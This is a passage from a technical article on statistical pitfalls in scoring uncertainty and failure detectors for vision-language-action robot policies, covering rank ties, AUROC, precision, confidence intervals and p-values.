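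7 × 1.5² + 2.5² + 3.5² + 4.5² = 54.5

Without ties, the ranks of the uncertainty scores are simply 1 to 10, and their squared deviations add up to 82.5. If the score orders the tasks perfectly, the products of the deviations add up to −54.5. The highest possible value is therefore

−ρ = 54.5 / √(82.5 × 54.5) = 0.81

More generally, when some of n tasks have tied success rates, the highest Spearman correlation that a score without ties can reach is √[1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(n³ − n)], where t is the number of tasks in a tied group and the sum is over all such groups. With ten tasks and one tied group, this ceiling is 0.997 for two tied tasks, 0.94 for five, 0.81 for seven and 0.52 for nine. Pearson's coefficient has no comparable ceiling and reaches 0.99 in the last example of the table.

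Any score that places the seven failing tasks above the other three gets a −ρ of at least 0.75, even if it orders those three exactly backward. A value between 0.75 and 0.81 here shows little more than that the score separates the two groups.

Replacing the perfectly ordered score with a cruder one, a flag that is 0 for the three tasks and 1 for the seven, raises −ρ from 0.81 to 0.98. The flag contains less information, but it ties the seven tasks, as the success rates do. The finer score has a lower −ρ because it gives those seven tasks different ranks even though they all had the same outcome. Some of those differences could be real. A policy might be much closer to managing one of the seven tasks than another, but a success rate of zero doesn't show that.

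Near ties cause the opposite problem, because a tiny difference counts as a full rank. Suppose each task has 150 runs and the policy succeeds once by luck on one of the seven tasks it had always failed. That task's success rate rises from zero to 0.7%, so it now ranks above the other six, which remain tied. Pearson's coefficient hardly changes. But for a score that orders the three good tasks correctly and places them below the rest, −ρ can now be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.89, depending only on where the score ranks the task with the one success.

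Scores can also differ only because of rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. Keller and colleagues found this among scores at the lowest possible value in a separate experiment, so they treated scores within 0.000001 of each other as ties before ranking them.

### The shortcut formula fails with ties

Many textbooks and papers calculate ρ with a shorter formula, where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of task i:

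ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

For the five tasks above, the differences are −4, −1, −1, 2 and 4. Their squares add up to 38, and 1 − 228/120 = −0.90, as before. But de Winter and colleagues give this version only for data without ties. It relies on the squared deviations of each set of ranks adding up to n(n² − 1)/12, and ties make that sum smaller.

The shortcut formula fails most clearly when the uncertainty score is the same for every task. Such a score contains no information, and the full formula gives zero divided by zero, so ρ is undefined. With average ranks, each of ten tasks gets rank 5.5. If the success rates all differ, Σdᵢ² is 82.5 and the shortcut gives 1 − 495/990 = 0.5, as it does for any number of tasks. If seven of the success rates are tied at zero, the shortcut gives 0.67, and if the policy fails at all ten tasks, it gives 1, a perfect correlation.

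With ties, reversing the score also changes the size of the coefficient that the shortcut gives. In the previous example, where the score orders the tasks perfectly and seven tasks tie at zero success, the true coefficient is −0.81 if the score measures uncertainty and +0.81 if it measures confidence. The shortcut gives −0.49 and +0.83, respectively. Two researchers using the shortcut on the same data could therefore report correlations of very different strength because one had reversed the score.

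The safe way to handle ties is to give them their average rank and then apply the full formula. If a program instead breaks ties by position in the list, a constant score gets the ranks 1 to 10, and the correlation depends on the arbitrary order of the tasks. In LIBERO-Long, the three tasks with a head start are the first three in the list. If the other seven tasks tied at zero success and a program broke all ties by position, a constant score would get a −ρ of about 0.3.

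Yin and colleagues define their objective with the shortcut formula for Spearman correlation and do not mention ties. Their results may still be correct, because their code may use a different formula. But the printed formula gives a wrong answer when each plan either succeeds or fails, because almost all the outcomes are tied.

### Ten household tasks before further training

Clusters, ties and differences in units all appear in Keller and colleagues' results for SmolVLA before the first round of further training. The policy had by then seen demonstrations of only three of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks. It succeeded in 70% to 88% of its runs on those three and almost always failed at the other seven. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three separately trained policies. KV-CTX and KV-DEC, the kernel-variance heads, are two versions of the group's own score for distance from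 the training data.

| Score | −ρ | −r |
|---|---|---|
| KV-DEC | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| KV-CTX | 0.84 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.02 |
| VFD | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
| GU | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
| Action-L2 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.06 |
| ACE | 0.72 ± 0.11 | 0.67 ± 0.05 |
| DECU | 0.50 ± 0.39 | 0.44 ± 0.11 |

The first five scores have nearly equal Spearman coefficients. KV-CTX leads VFD by 0.01, and for a single policy, the smallest possible change in the order of ten untied tasks moves ρ by 0.012. The Pearson coefficients of the same five scores range from 0.66 to 0.96, with GU overtaking VFD and Action-L2 dropping to the level of ACE.

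Spearman and Pearson correlations also disagree in the paired comparison between KV-CTX and VFD, which averages the results before the first round and after the tenth. KV-CTX was ahead by 0.02 in −ρ (95% interval −0.02 to 0.09) and by 0.18 in −r (95% interval 0.11 to 0.25). The first result alone would suggest no clear difference, while the second would suggest a clear advantage for KV-CTX.

The tie ceiling probably explains why the Spearman values are so close together. If the seven untrained tasks had tied exactly, every uncertainty score that separated them from the other three would have had a Spearman correlation between 0.75 and 0.81. The leading scores had correlations of 0.81 or slightly higher, and values above the ceiling were possible because some of the ties were not exact.

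Keller and colleagues also correlated success with the number of demonstrations of each task, which was zero for all seven untrained tasks, and got an average Spearman correlation of 0.94 across the three policies. If even one of the seven tasks had a different success rate from the rest, the correlation for that policy could have been at most 0.92. So for at least one policy, all seven must have tied. If the other two policies each had six tasks tied at zero and one just above, the correlation with demonstration count could average 0.94, and a score without ties could average at most 0.86, which is what KV-DEC reached. This reconstruction is plausible, but other patterns could produce the same averages. It suggests that the best scores were at or near the highest possible −ρ, so −ρ could hardly have distinguished between them.

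Pearson's coefficient has no such ceiling, but it depends on how the scores are spaced. Keller and colleagues attribute the near-linear fit of KV-CTX to the clean split between the two groups of tasks. The kernel variance is very low and tightly grouped for the three familiar tasks and much higher for the other seven, and the success rates split the same way. Two compact groups always lie close to a straight line, because a line can pass through both centres. The high −r is therefore weak evidence that success falls linearly as the score rises.

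The gap between VFD and GU may partly come from how each score scales with disagreement. VFD is built from squared differences between two copies of the policy, so doubling all the differences makes it four times as large. GU is built from logarithms, so the same change raises it by a roughly fixed amount. Among tasks on which the copies disagree strongly, VFD therefore spreads the scores farther apart than GU does. Those tasks all have success rates near zero, so the extra spread only weakens the linear relation.

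A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the typical difference between the two copies is 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on three tasks with success rates of 88%, 79% and 70%, and 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on seven tasks with no successes. Then −r is 0.66 if the score is the squared difference and 0.93 if it is the logarithm of the difference. Both scores rank the tasks in the same order, so −ρ is 0.81 for both.

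The claim that units contribute to the published gap is an inference from the two formulas. Recalculating −r with the logarithm of each task's mean VFD would test it. If the result came close to GU's 0.89, the unit would explain most of the gap, but there are two reasons to doubt that it explains all of it. Action-L2 uses plain rather than squared distances and still had a lower −r than VFD, although it also picks up the ordinary spread of a single policy's movements. GU is also not simply the logarithm of VFD, since it compares only the finished movements.

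GU's advantage also didn't last. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, its −r was 0.47 (standard deviation 0.40) and VFD's was 0.54 (standard deviation 0.29). The standard deviations are too large to tell which score did better here either.

### Which coefficient to report

Spearman's coefficient suits decisions that depend only on order, such as which three of ten tasks a person should supervise. Römer and colleagues note that ρ reaches −1 if and only if success falls strictly as uncertainty rises. It therefore cannot reach −1 when a group of tasks has equal success rates. Yin and colleagues prefer Spearman's coefficient because it does not require a linear relation or normally distributed data. Pearson's coefficient can also be calculated without normal data, but its usual significance tests rely on stronger assumptions, and long tails make the coefficient less stable.

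De Winter and colleagues measured that instability by drawing many samples from known populations. With normally distributed data and a strong correlation of 0.8, Spearman's coefficient varied more from sample to sample, with a standard deviation up to 18% higher than Pearson's. With long-tailed data and a correlation of 0.4, Pearson's varied more, by 13.5% in samples of 18 and 27% in samples of 1,000. They found the same pattern in real data from a questionnaire on driving errors, where most people answered "never" to most questions. In samples of 200 from that data, Spearman's coefficient was on average closer than Pearson's to the full population's Pearson correlation. They recommend Pearson's for data with light tails and Spearman's for data with heavy tails or outliers. A score built from squared differences, like VFD, can easily have a long tail.

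Pearson's coefficient is the right one if the size of the score matters and a straight line is a sensible model. Its square is the share of the variation in success rates that the best-fitting line accounts for. Before the first round of further training, this was roughly 56% for VFD and 88% for KV-CTX. That difference matters if a researcher wants to predict success from the raw score with a straight line. If a curve is acceptable, a low −r is a reason to transform the score rather than discard it.

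Both coefficients are easy to report, and a large gap between them is a useful warning. *Effects of Influential Points and Sample Size on the Selection and Replicability* (2022) uses such gaps to screen variables and treats large ones as possible signs of outliers or a non-linear relation. For robot tasks, a large gap may also come from ties. It also helps to state how many tasks share a success rate, how the software ranked them, and whether anyone transformed the scores before averaging.

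Spearman and Pearson correlations can agree closely whether tasks are evenly spread or fall into two clusters. Two clusters with the right order inside each give a −ρ of 1.00 and a −r of 0.99, as do evenly spread tasks that lie nearly on a straight line. A scatter plot shows the difference and, with ten tasks, needs little space. A logarithmic axis makes long-tailed scores easier to read, and marking the tasks that already had demonstrations shows whether they form a separate group. For the policies that Keller and colleagues tested before further training, the plot would have three points near the top and seven along the bottom. With no tasks in between, neither coefficient could show whether a score identifies tasks of medium difficulty.

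## When each run is only a success or a failure

When each data point is a single run, the outcome is either 0 or 1, and the Spearman and Pearson correlations both depend on how often the policy succeeds as well as on how good the uncertainty score is. An example with six invented runs shows this.

| Run | Score | Outcome | Rank of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | success | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | success | 2 |
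| 3 | 4 | failure | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | success | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | success | 5 |
| 6 | 9 | failure | 6 |

With a yes-or-no outcome, Pearson's r is called the point-biserial correlation, and its formula becomes

−r = [(m_F − m_S) / s] · √(p(1 − p))

Here m_F and m_S are the mean scores of the failures and the successes, s is the standard deviation of all the scores (dividing by the number of runs), and p is the success rate. In the example, m_F is 6.5, m_S is 4.25, s is 2.38 and p is 2/3, so −r is 0.45.

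The factor √(p(1 − p)) is 0.5 when half the runs succeed, but 0.22 when 95% do. Suppose the policy improves, so that the table contains ten copies of each success, with the same score, and the same two failures. The score separates failures from successes exactly as well as before, but −r drops from 0.45 to 0.24.

AUROC avoids this problem because it compares each failure with each success. Two failures and four successes make eight pairs. The failure with a score of 9 is above all four successes, and the one with a score of 4 is above two of them, so AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75. With ten copies of each success, it is 60/80, which is still 0.75. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) explains that AUROC is the count used in the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, a standard comparison of two groups, divided by the number of pairs. If every run succeeds, there are no pairs, so AUROC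 is undefined.

### From AUROC to Spearman's correlation

When no scores are tied, AUROC and the success rate together determine Spearman's correlation. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r applied to ranks, so the point-biserial formula also works with ranks in place of scores. It then uses the difference between the mean ranks of successful and failed runs, and the standard deviation of all the ranks.

A run's rank is one plus the number of runs with lower scores. With n_F failures and n_S successes, a failure has on average AUROC · n_S successes and (n_F − 1)/2 other failures below it. A success has on average (1 − AUROC) · n_F failures and (n_S − 1)/2 other successes below it. The mean rank of failures minus the mean rank of successes is therefore n(AUROC − ½), where n is the total number of runs. In the six-run example, this is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which matches the difference between the mean ranks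 of 4.5 and 3.

The standard deviation of the ranks 1 to n is close to n/√12 in a large sample. Therefore

−ρ = n(AUROC − ½) · (√12/n) · √(p(1 − p)) = (2 · AUROC − 1) · √(3p(1 − p))

The table shows how much −ρ changes with the success rate when AUROC stays the same.

| AUROC | p = 50% | p = 80% | p = 90% | p = 95% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (perfect ranking) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
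| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

An uncertainty score that ranks runs perfectly on a policy that succeeds 90% of the time gets the same −ρ as a score with an AUROC of 0.80 on a policy that succeeds half the time. The first row shows the same ceiling that ties among task success rates create. The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a policy that almost always fails lowers the correlation as much as one that almost always succeeds.

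Run-level correlations from policies with different success rates therefore can't be compared directly, and a better policy can make the same score look worse. Several scores can be compared on the same runs, because the factor √(3p(1 − p)) is the same for all of them. If none of the scores has ties, −ρ and AUROC rank them in the same order.

Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, propose a measure without this ceiling, the coefficient of monotone association. For yes-or-no outcomes it equals AUROC. When neither quantity has ties, it equals (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is Spearman's correlation between uncertainty and failure. It also covers cases between these two, such as success rates from three runs per condition, which can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

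### The same effect in published results

Two studies of failure detectors for VLAs report both AUROC and success rates. *SAFE* (2025) tests its learned failure predictor, also called SAFE, on tasks left out of training. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests its disagreement score, PFD, on the VLA π0.5. It uses 12 sets of LIBERO tasks, altered by changing the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings, with 500 runs per set.

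The last column of the table below applies the formula above to the published AUROCs and overall success rates. The values for SAFE are rougher because its AUROCs cover only the left-out tasks.

| Detector and test | Success rate | AUROC | Implied −ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE on OpenVLA | 54% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| SAFE on π0 | 85% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| PFD, LIBERO-10, objects moved | 11% | 0.85 | 0.38 |
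| PFD, LIBERO-10, new surroundings | 71% | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| PFD, LIBERO-Spatial, objects moved | 44% | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| PFD, LIBERO-Spatial, objects look different | 98% | 0.95 | 0.23 |

In the last two rows, PFD separates failures from successes almost equally well, but one correlation would be more than three times the other. A reader who saw only the correlation of 0.23 would probably dismiss the score, although even a perfect ranking could reach only 0.25 in that row.

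AUROC is easier to compare across policies, but it can also shift when the success rate changes. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R² via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (Dey and Zipunnikov, 2019) assumes that a yes-or-no outcome comes from a hidden continuous quantity crossing a cutoff. For a robot, this quantity could be how well the run went. If its correlation with the score stays at 0.4, the paper's formulas give an AUROC of 0.68 when half the runs fail and 0.79 when only 1% do. Over the same change in failure rate, −ρ would fall from 0.32 to 0.10. Stricter or looser success criteria could therefore change AUROC even if the robot's behavior stayed the same.

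### Few failures and many false alarms

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a robot that stops when its uncertainty is too high uses only one. When failures are rare, most of the robot's stops can be false alarms even if the AUROC is high.

Suppose a policy fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, and an alarm catches 80% of the failures but also stops 10% of the runs that would have succeeded. A score with an AUROC of 0.93 could produce these rates if the scores of failures and successes followed normal distributions with the same spread.

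| | Run would fail | Run would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, here 16/20, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16/114, or 14%. About six out of seven alarms are false, so whoever responds to them may soon stop taking them seriously. If the policy failed in half of its runs, the same threshold would give 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of 89%. AUROC and recall would not change.

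Ordinary accuracy is even harder to interpret. In the example it is 90%, which is worse than the 98% for a detector that never gives an alarm. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* reports accuracy next to AUROC for OpenVLA's token entropy. On LIBERO-Object, the version with the highest AUROC (0.79) had the lowest accuracy (69%). The policy succeeded in 68% of its runs, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate. On LIBERO-10, the best version's accuracy was 74%, clearly better than the 54% from always predicting success.

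Balanced accuracy corrects for the share of failures, but it can also hide false alarms. In the last row of the PFD table, the policy failed in only 11 of 500 runs, and PFD's balanced accuracy was 0.905. Three different results fit that number:

| Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 11 | 4 | 69% |
| 10 of 11 | 48 | 17% |
| 11 of 11 | 93 | 11% |

For someone who has to respond to the alarms, these are very different detectors.

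A score can also rank runs well but have a badly placed threshold. On one of the 12 sets of tasks, the entropy score ACE had an AUROC of 0.85 but a balanced accuracy of 0.54, close to chance. The threshold came from successful runs on the unaltered tasks and didn't suit the altered ones.

### How recent failure detectors are scored

AUROC is the most common measure in these studies, usually reported alongside at least one that depends on a threshold. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses precision and recall instead. Its detector raises an alarm if the policy's internal features are far from the training data or if successive plans contradict each other.

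| Detector | Main measures | Success rates of the policies tested |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | AUROC, balanced accuracy, detection time | 54% to 85% on LIBERO-10; 50% by design on a real robot |
| PFD | AUROC, balanced accuracy, detection time | 11% to 98% in simulation; 60% on a real robot |
| VLA-FAIL | Area under the precision–recall curve, area for detection time | 59% to 90% in simulation; 21% to 72% on a real robot |

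SAFE's better version averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on unseen tasks in simulation. The best alternative, which used the distance from stored successes and failures, averaged 0.74. On a real robot, no detector exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks. For that test, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. The equal split makes good use of robot time and doesn't affect AUROC within a task, but precision measured on such data would be far too high for a policy that rarely fails.

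PFD had the highest average AUROC over its 12 sets of tasks, 0.87 against 0.84 for ACE, although each of the two was ahead on six. The scores are maximums over whole runs, so differences in run length may have inflated all of these values. Random network distillation, the kind of imitation-error score that Yin and colleagues use, averaged only 0.74 in simulation but was ahead of PFD by 0.95 to 0.86 on a real robot with an unfamiliar black cup.

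Seligmann and colleagues let every run on the real robot continue to the time limit, even after a success, so that run length can't indicate the outcome. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking gets an area roughly equal to the share of failures, so what counts as a good score depends on how often the runs fail. On a drawer task where 28% of runs failed, the detector ACE scored 0.31 for the policy π0.5, about the same as chance. On a stacking task where 79% of runs failed, another detector, STAC, scored 0.59 for the policy X-VLA, which is higher than ACE's score but far worse than chance.

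The same problem affects comparisons of one detector on two policies. In simulated tasks with varied objects, VLA-FAIL had a precision of 88% on X-VLA, which failed in 37% of its runs, and 48% on π0.5, which failed in 12%. Its recall and balanced accuracy on π0.5 imply that it gave a false alarm in 11% of successful runs. If π0.5 had failed in 37% of its runs, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of 80%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the policies' success rates rather than from the detector.

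Seligmann and colleagues also introduce a measure that combines precision with speed. For each failed run, it takes the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the run, or 1 if there is no alarm. The score is the area under the curve of the average time against precision, from the failure rate to 1, and lower is better. A detector that never gives an alarm scores the policy's success rate, so the scale differs from task to task. For X-VLA, VLA-FAIL scored 0.22 on the drawer task and 0.11 on a task with a toy mixer. Although the second score is half the first, both are just under a third of the worst possible values for their tasks, 0.71 and 0.34.

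Measures with similar names can have different scales. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports an "early" AUROC that counts only alarms raised before the failure and covers only false-alarm rates up to 40%. A random score would get at most 0.2 on this measure, compared with 0.5 on standard AUROC.

The same measure can also appear under different names. *SentryVLA* (2026) reports Spearman's correlation with task outcomes, AUROC, and A₁₂, which is the same as AUROC. If all three come from the same runs with yes-or-no outcomes, they are a single piece of evidence.

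Recall and the false-alarm rate are the most useful pair to publish, because a reader can combine them with any failure rate. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) gives both for a detector that decides before the robot moves. On LIBERO, the detector caught 80% of failures and wrongly stopped 12% of successes. If those rates carried over to other policies, 87% of its alarms would be correct for a policy that fails half the time, but only 25% for one that fails in 5% of its runs.

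## How much a correlation over few tasks and few runs can show

Römer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 ± 0.03 between velocity-field disagreement (VFD) and success on SmolVLA, where 0.03 is the standard deviation across three repetitions of the experiment on the same ten tasks. It doesn't measure how much the correlation might change with ten other tasks, which could be a lot. The success rates add a separate error because each is estimated from a limited number of runs.

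### Ten tasks

The usual way to estimate the error from a small number of points is Fisher's transformation. Correlations can't exceed 1, so their sampling errors are lopsided near the top of the scale. The transformation stretches the scale until the errors are roughly normal, with a size that depends only on the number of points n:

z = ½ · ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

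For r = 0.71 and ten tasks, z is 0.887 and its standard error is 1/√7, or 0.378. The 95% interval for z is 0.887 ± 1.96 × 0.378, or 0.146 to 1.628, which converts back to correlations of 0.15 to 0.93. A correlation of 0.71 over ten tasks is therefore compatible with either a weak relation or a very strong one.

The interval for Spearman's coefficient should be wider. A common adjustment multiplies the standard error by √(1 + ρ²/2), here 1.12, which gives an interval of 0.06 to 0.94. Both intervals shrink slowly as the number of tasks grows, as the table shows.

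| Independent tasks | 95% interval for r = 0.71 | 95% interval for ρ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 to 0.93 | 0.06 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.39 to 0.88 | 0.34 to 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.51 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.80 |

These intervals treat the tasks as an independent random sample from a larger population of tasks, and Fisher's formula also assumes that scores and success rates are jointly normal. LIBERO-Long fits neither assumption well. Three of its ten tasks put groceries in a basket, and one of those uses the alphabet soup from one of the other two and the cream cheese from the other. Related tasks provide less information than unrelated ones, so the real interval is probably wider. The published 0.71 is also an average of correlations over 15 rounds of training. The interval of 0.15 to 0.93 is therefore only a rough guide to the uncertainty in a correlation over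 ten tasks, and not an exact error bar for that study.

Having few tasks adds error only if the correlation is meant to generalize to other tasks. If a robot will only ever do these ten tasks, they are the whole population, and the remaining error comes from having few runs and from random variation in training.

### Few runs per task

If a policy succeeds at a task with true probability p, the success rate measured over m independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/m. At p = 0.5, the standard error is 9 percentage points for 30 runs and 29 points for 3 runs.

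This noise weakens a correlation in a predictable way. Write the measured success rate as the true one plus an error. If the error has nothing to do with the uncertainty score, it leaves the covariance between score and success unchanged on average. It does add to the variance of the success rates, which is in the denominator of Pearson's formula. Therefore

observed r ≈ true r × √reliability

reliability = variance of true success rates / (variance of true success rates + average of p(1 − p)/m)

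Suppose the true success rates lie near 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, so their variance is 0.04. With 30 runs per task, the noise adds 0.25/30, or 0.0083. The reliability is 0.04/0.0483 = 0.83, and its square root is 0.91. With three runs, the noise adds 0.083, the reliability drops to 0.32, and only 57% of the correlation is left. (Using 0.25 for every task slightly exaggerates the loss. The exact averages would give 92% and 60%.)

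| Runs per task | Share of r kept, true rates vary by 0.2 | Share of r kept, true rates vary by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 33% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% |
| 30 | 91% | 74% |
| 150 | 98% | 93% |

With three runs per task, a true correlation of 0.71 would thus appear as about 0.40, and another score's 0.62 as about 0.35. Correlations for all scores tested on the same runs shrink by the same factor, which favors none of them but narrows the gaps between them. Fisher's interval doesn't correct for this, because it is built around the weakened correlation. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability does, but it also enlarges the sampling error and can produce impossible values, such as 1.05 from an observed 0.60 with three runs per task.

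How much the noise from few runs weakens the correlation depends heavily on how much success rates differ between tasks. Before further training, SmolVLA did well on three of the LIBERO-Long tasks and almost always failed at the other seven. A task that always fails produces no binomial noise, and the success rates of the two groups were very far apart, so even three runs per task would have kept about 94% of the correlation. The noise becomes a problem later in training, when the success rates are closer together.

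The formula is derived for Pearson's coefficient and only approximates the effect on Spearman's. It also requires that luck in the runs doesn't affect the score. This is true of a score taken from the first observation, but may not be true of one averaged over the same runs that determine the success rate, since a dropped bowl can change both.

Robot studies often run too few trials. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) studies evaluators, such as simulators, that stand in for real robot trials. It examines four real-robot experiments that report the number of trials behind each success rate. If each true rate can be anywhere in its 95% interval, even a perfect evaluator could not guarantee choosing a policy within five percentage points of the best on any of the four full tables of results. One automatic scorer chose the best policy for every task in the published data. Even so, with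 50 trials per success rate, it could guarantee choices only within 30 points of the best, and a five-point guarantee would take about a thousand trials per rate.

### What three training runs reveal

Keller and colleagues trained their policies three times with different random seeds and tested them with 150 runs per task. Before further training, the Spearman correlations for the five best of the baseline and kernel-variance scores varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.04 or 0.05. After ten rounds of training with randomly chosen demonstrations, most of these correlations varied far more.

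| Score, after ten rounds | −ρ, mean ± standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|
| KV-CTX | 0.69 ± 0.16 |
| VFD | 0.66 ± 0.27 |
| KV-DEC | 0.64 ± 0.35 |
| GU | 0.50 ± 0.40 |
| Action-L2 | 0.32 ± 0.14 |
| DECU | 0.24 ± 0.42 |
| ACE | 0.15 ± 0.28 |

Individual correlations of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 would produce the figures for generative uncertainty (GU). Someone who had trained the policy only once could then have called the score useless or excellent, depending on the run. With three seeds, a 95% interval for GU's mean correlation, based on the t-distribution, would be 0.50 ± 0.99, which includes every possible positive correlation.

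With 150 runs per task, the standard error of a success rate is at most about 4 percentage points, which is too small to explain much of this variation. The more likely cause is that each seed produces a policy with different strengths, and ten tasks are too few to average out the differences. If a score had no relation to success, its Spearman correlation over ten untied tasks would have a standard deviation of 1/√9, or 0.33. DECU's standard deviation of 0.42 across seeds is about that size. Each score's standard deviation is also imprecise because it comes from only three values, so Action-L2's 0.14 doesn't show that it is steadier than GU.

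Römer and colleagues' ± 0.03 for VFD is much smaller than Keller and colleagues' ± 0.27, although both groups used three seeds and the same ten tasks. One reason is that the smaller figure describes averages over 15 rounds, and averaging removes much of the variation between rounds. Using the same t-distribution, 0.71 ± 0.03 gives an interval of 0.64 to 0.78 for the average result over many repeats of the experiment on these ten tasks.

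Averaging over rounds and seeds reduces noise but doesn't add tasks. Suppose that a set of ten tasks typically gives a correlation 0.2 above or below the one for all household tasks, and that each round of each seed adds independent noise of 0.3. The total error is then √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 for one round of one seed, and √(0.2² + 0.3²/45) = 0.205 for the average of 15 rounds of three seeds. More rounds could not bring it below 0.2. The real gain from averaging is smaller because each round starts from the previous round's policy, so the rounds are not independent.

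### Comparing two scores on the same policies

Two scores can have wide, overlapping intervals even if one is consistently better, because a seed that is bad for one is often bad for the other. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

so anything that moves both scores together cancels out. Averaged over the results before further training and after ten rounds, KV-DEC had a −ρ of 0.75 ± 0.17 and GU had 0.66 ± 0.19. If the two varied independently, their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.25. If their results across seeds had a correlation of 0.95, it would be only 0.06. Keller and colleagues' paired comparison puts the difference at 0.09, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.13. The difference is smaller than either standard deviation, but the interval excludes zero. Against VFD, KV-DEC's advantage was 0.003, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.06.

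Those intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by resampling its data at each level:

1. Within each task, draw 50 conditions at random from the 50 that the robot attempted. Some appear more than once and others not at all. The three runs from a condition stay together.
2. Draw three seeds from the three available, again allowing repeats.
3. Recalculate the correlations for all scores from this one draw, and take the differences.
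4. Do this 2,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Keeping the runs together matters because three runs from one condition are not independent evidence about the task. Using the same draw for every score makes the comparison paired.

Three seeds are a weak basis for the second step. Any particular seed comes up all three times in 1/27 (3.7%) of the draws, which is more than the 2.5% that lies beyond each end of the interval. The ends are therefore close to the results for the least and most favorable seeds, and an interval above zero shows little more than that the same score did better on all three seeds. If neither score were better, one of them would still come out ahead on all three seeds a quarter of the time.

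The procedure also never resamples tasks. Keller and colleagues say that their intervals describe uncertainty for the evaluated tasks rather than variation across unseen ones. A researcher could also resample the ten tasks with replacement, but each resample would contain only about 6.5 different tasks on average. Before further training, the policy could do three of the tasks, and about 3% of resamples would contain none of them. The correlation in those resamples would depend on tiny differences among tasks that the policy almost always fails. Resampling can show that ten tasks are too few, but the researcher would still need to test more tasks to solve the problem.

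### What a p-value adds

A p-value against zero correlation is the probability of a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if score and success were unrelated. For ten independent tasks and a correlation of 0.71, it is about 0.02. This is evidence of some relation, but it doesn't show that the relation is strong, that the score beats another score, or that it would predict success within a task.

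With many data points, even a negligible correlation can have a very small p-value. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) used two multimodal models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge 1,032 videos of simulated robot runs. It tested whether a model's uncertainty about its verdict, calculated from its output probabilities, rose with the size of its error, which would give a positive ρ. The error ranged from 0, for a correct verdict on both success and quality, to 5, for the worst possible verdict. The uncertainty here is a judge's rather than a robot's, but the statistics are the same.

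| Task (videos) | GPT-4.1: ρ | GPT-4.1: p | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ρ | Gemini 2.5 Flash: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near (282) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.0003 |
| Pick up (396) | 0.22 | < 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| Put in (132) | −0.02 | 0.66 | 0.31 | < 0.0001 |
| Put on (222) | 0.17 | < 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

All four of Gemini's correlations are statistically significant at the 0.05 level, but three of them are below 0.1. The correlation of 0.05 on the pick-up task accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in ranks, yet it has a smaller p-value than a correlation of 0.71 over ten tasks. The results also depend on the combination of model and task. On the put-in task, Gemini had the highest correlation in the table and GPT-4.1 had none, while on the pick-up task GPT-4.1 had a higher correlation than Gemini. Saurabh and colleagues conclude that the correlations are too low for uncertainty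 to predict whether a verdict is correct.

Some of the p-values are probably too small as well. Gemini's correlation on the pick-up task (0.048 before rounding) gives p = 0.0077 only with about 3,000 data points, but there were 396 videos. Each model judged every video ten times, and the calculation seems to have counted repeated verdicts on one video as separate points. Gemini's answers hardly changed between repetitions, so the repetitions added almost no information. With one point per video and the same correlations, only three of the six significant results would still have p-values below 0.05, and Gemini's p-value on the pick-up task would be about 0.34.

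A large p-value is also easy to misread, because a real correlation can often miss significance when there are few tasks. With ten tasks, a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.63 to reach p < 0.05. If the true correlation is 0.4, only about one experiment in five will reach that threshold, and those that do will overstate the correlation by more than half. If researchers publish only their significant results, the score will look much better in the literature than it is.

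### Pooled points and the cost of a wrong order

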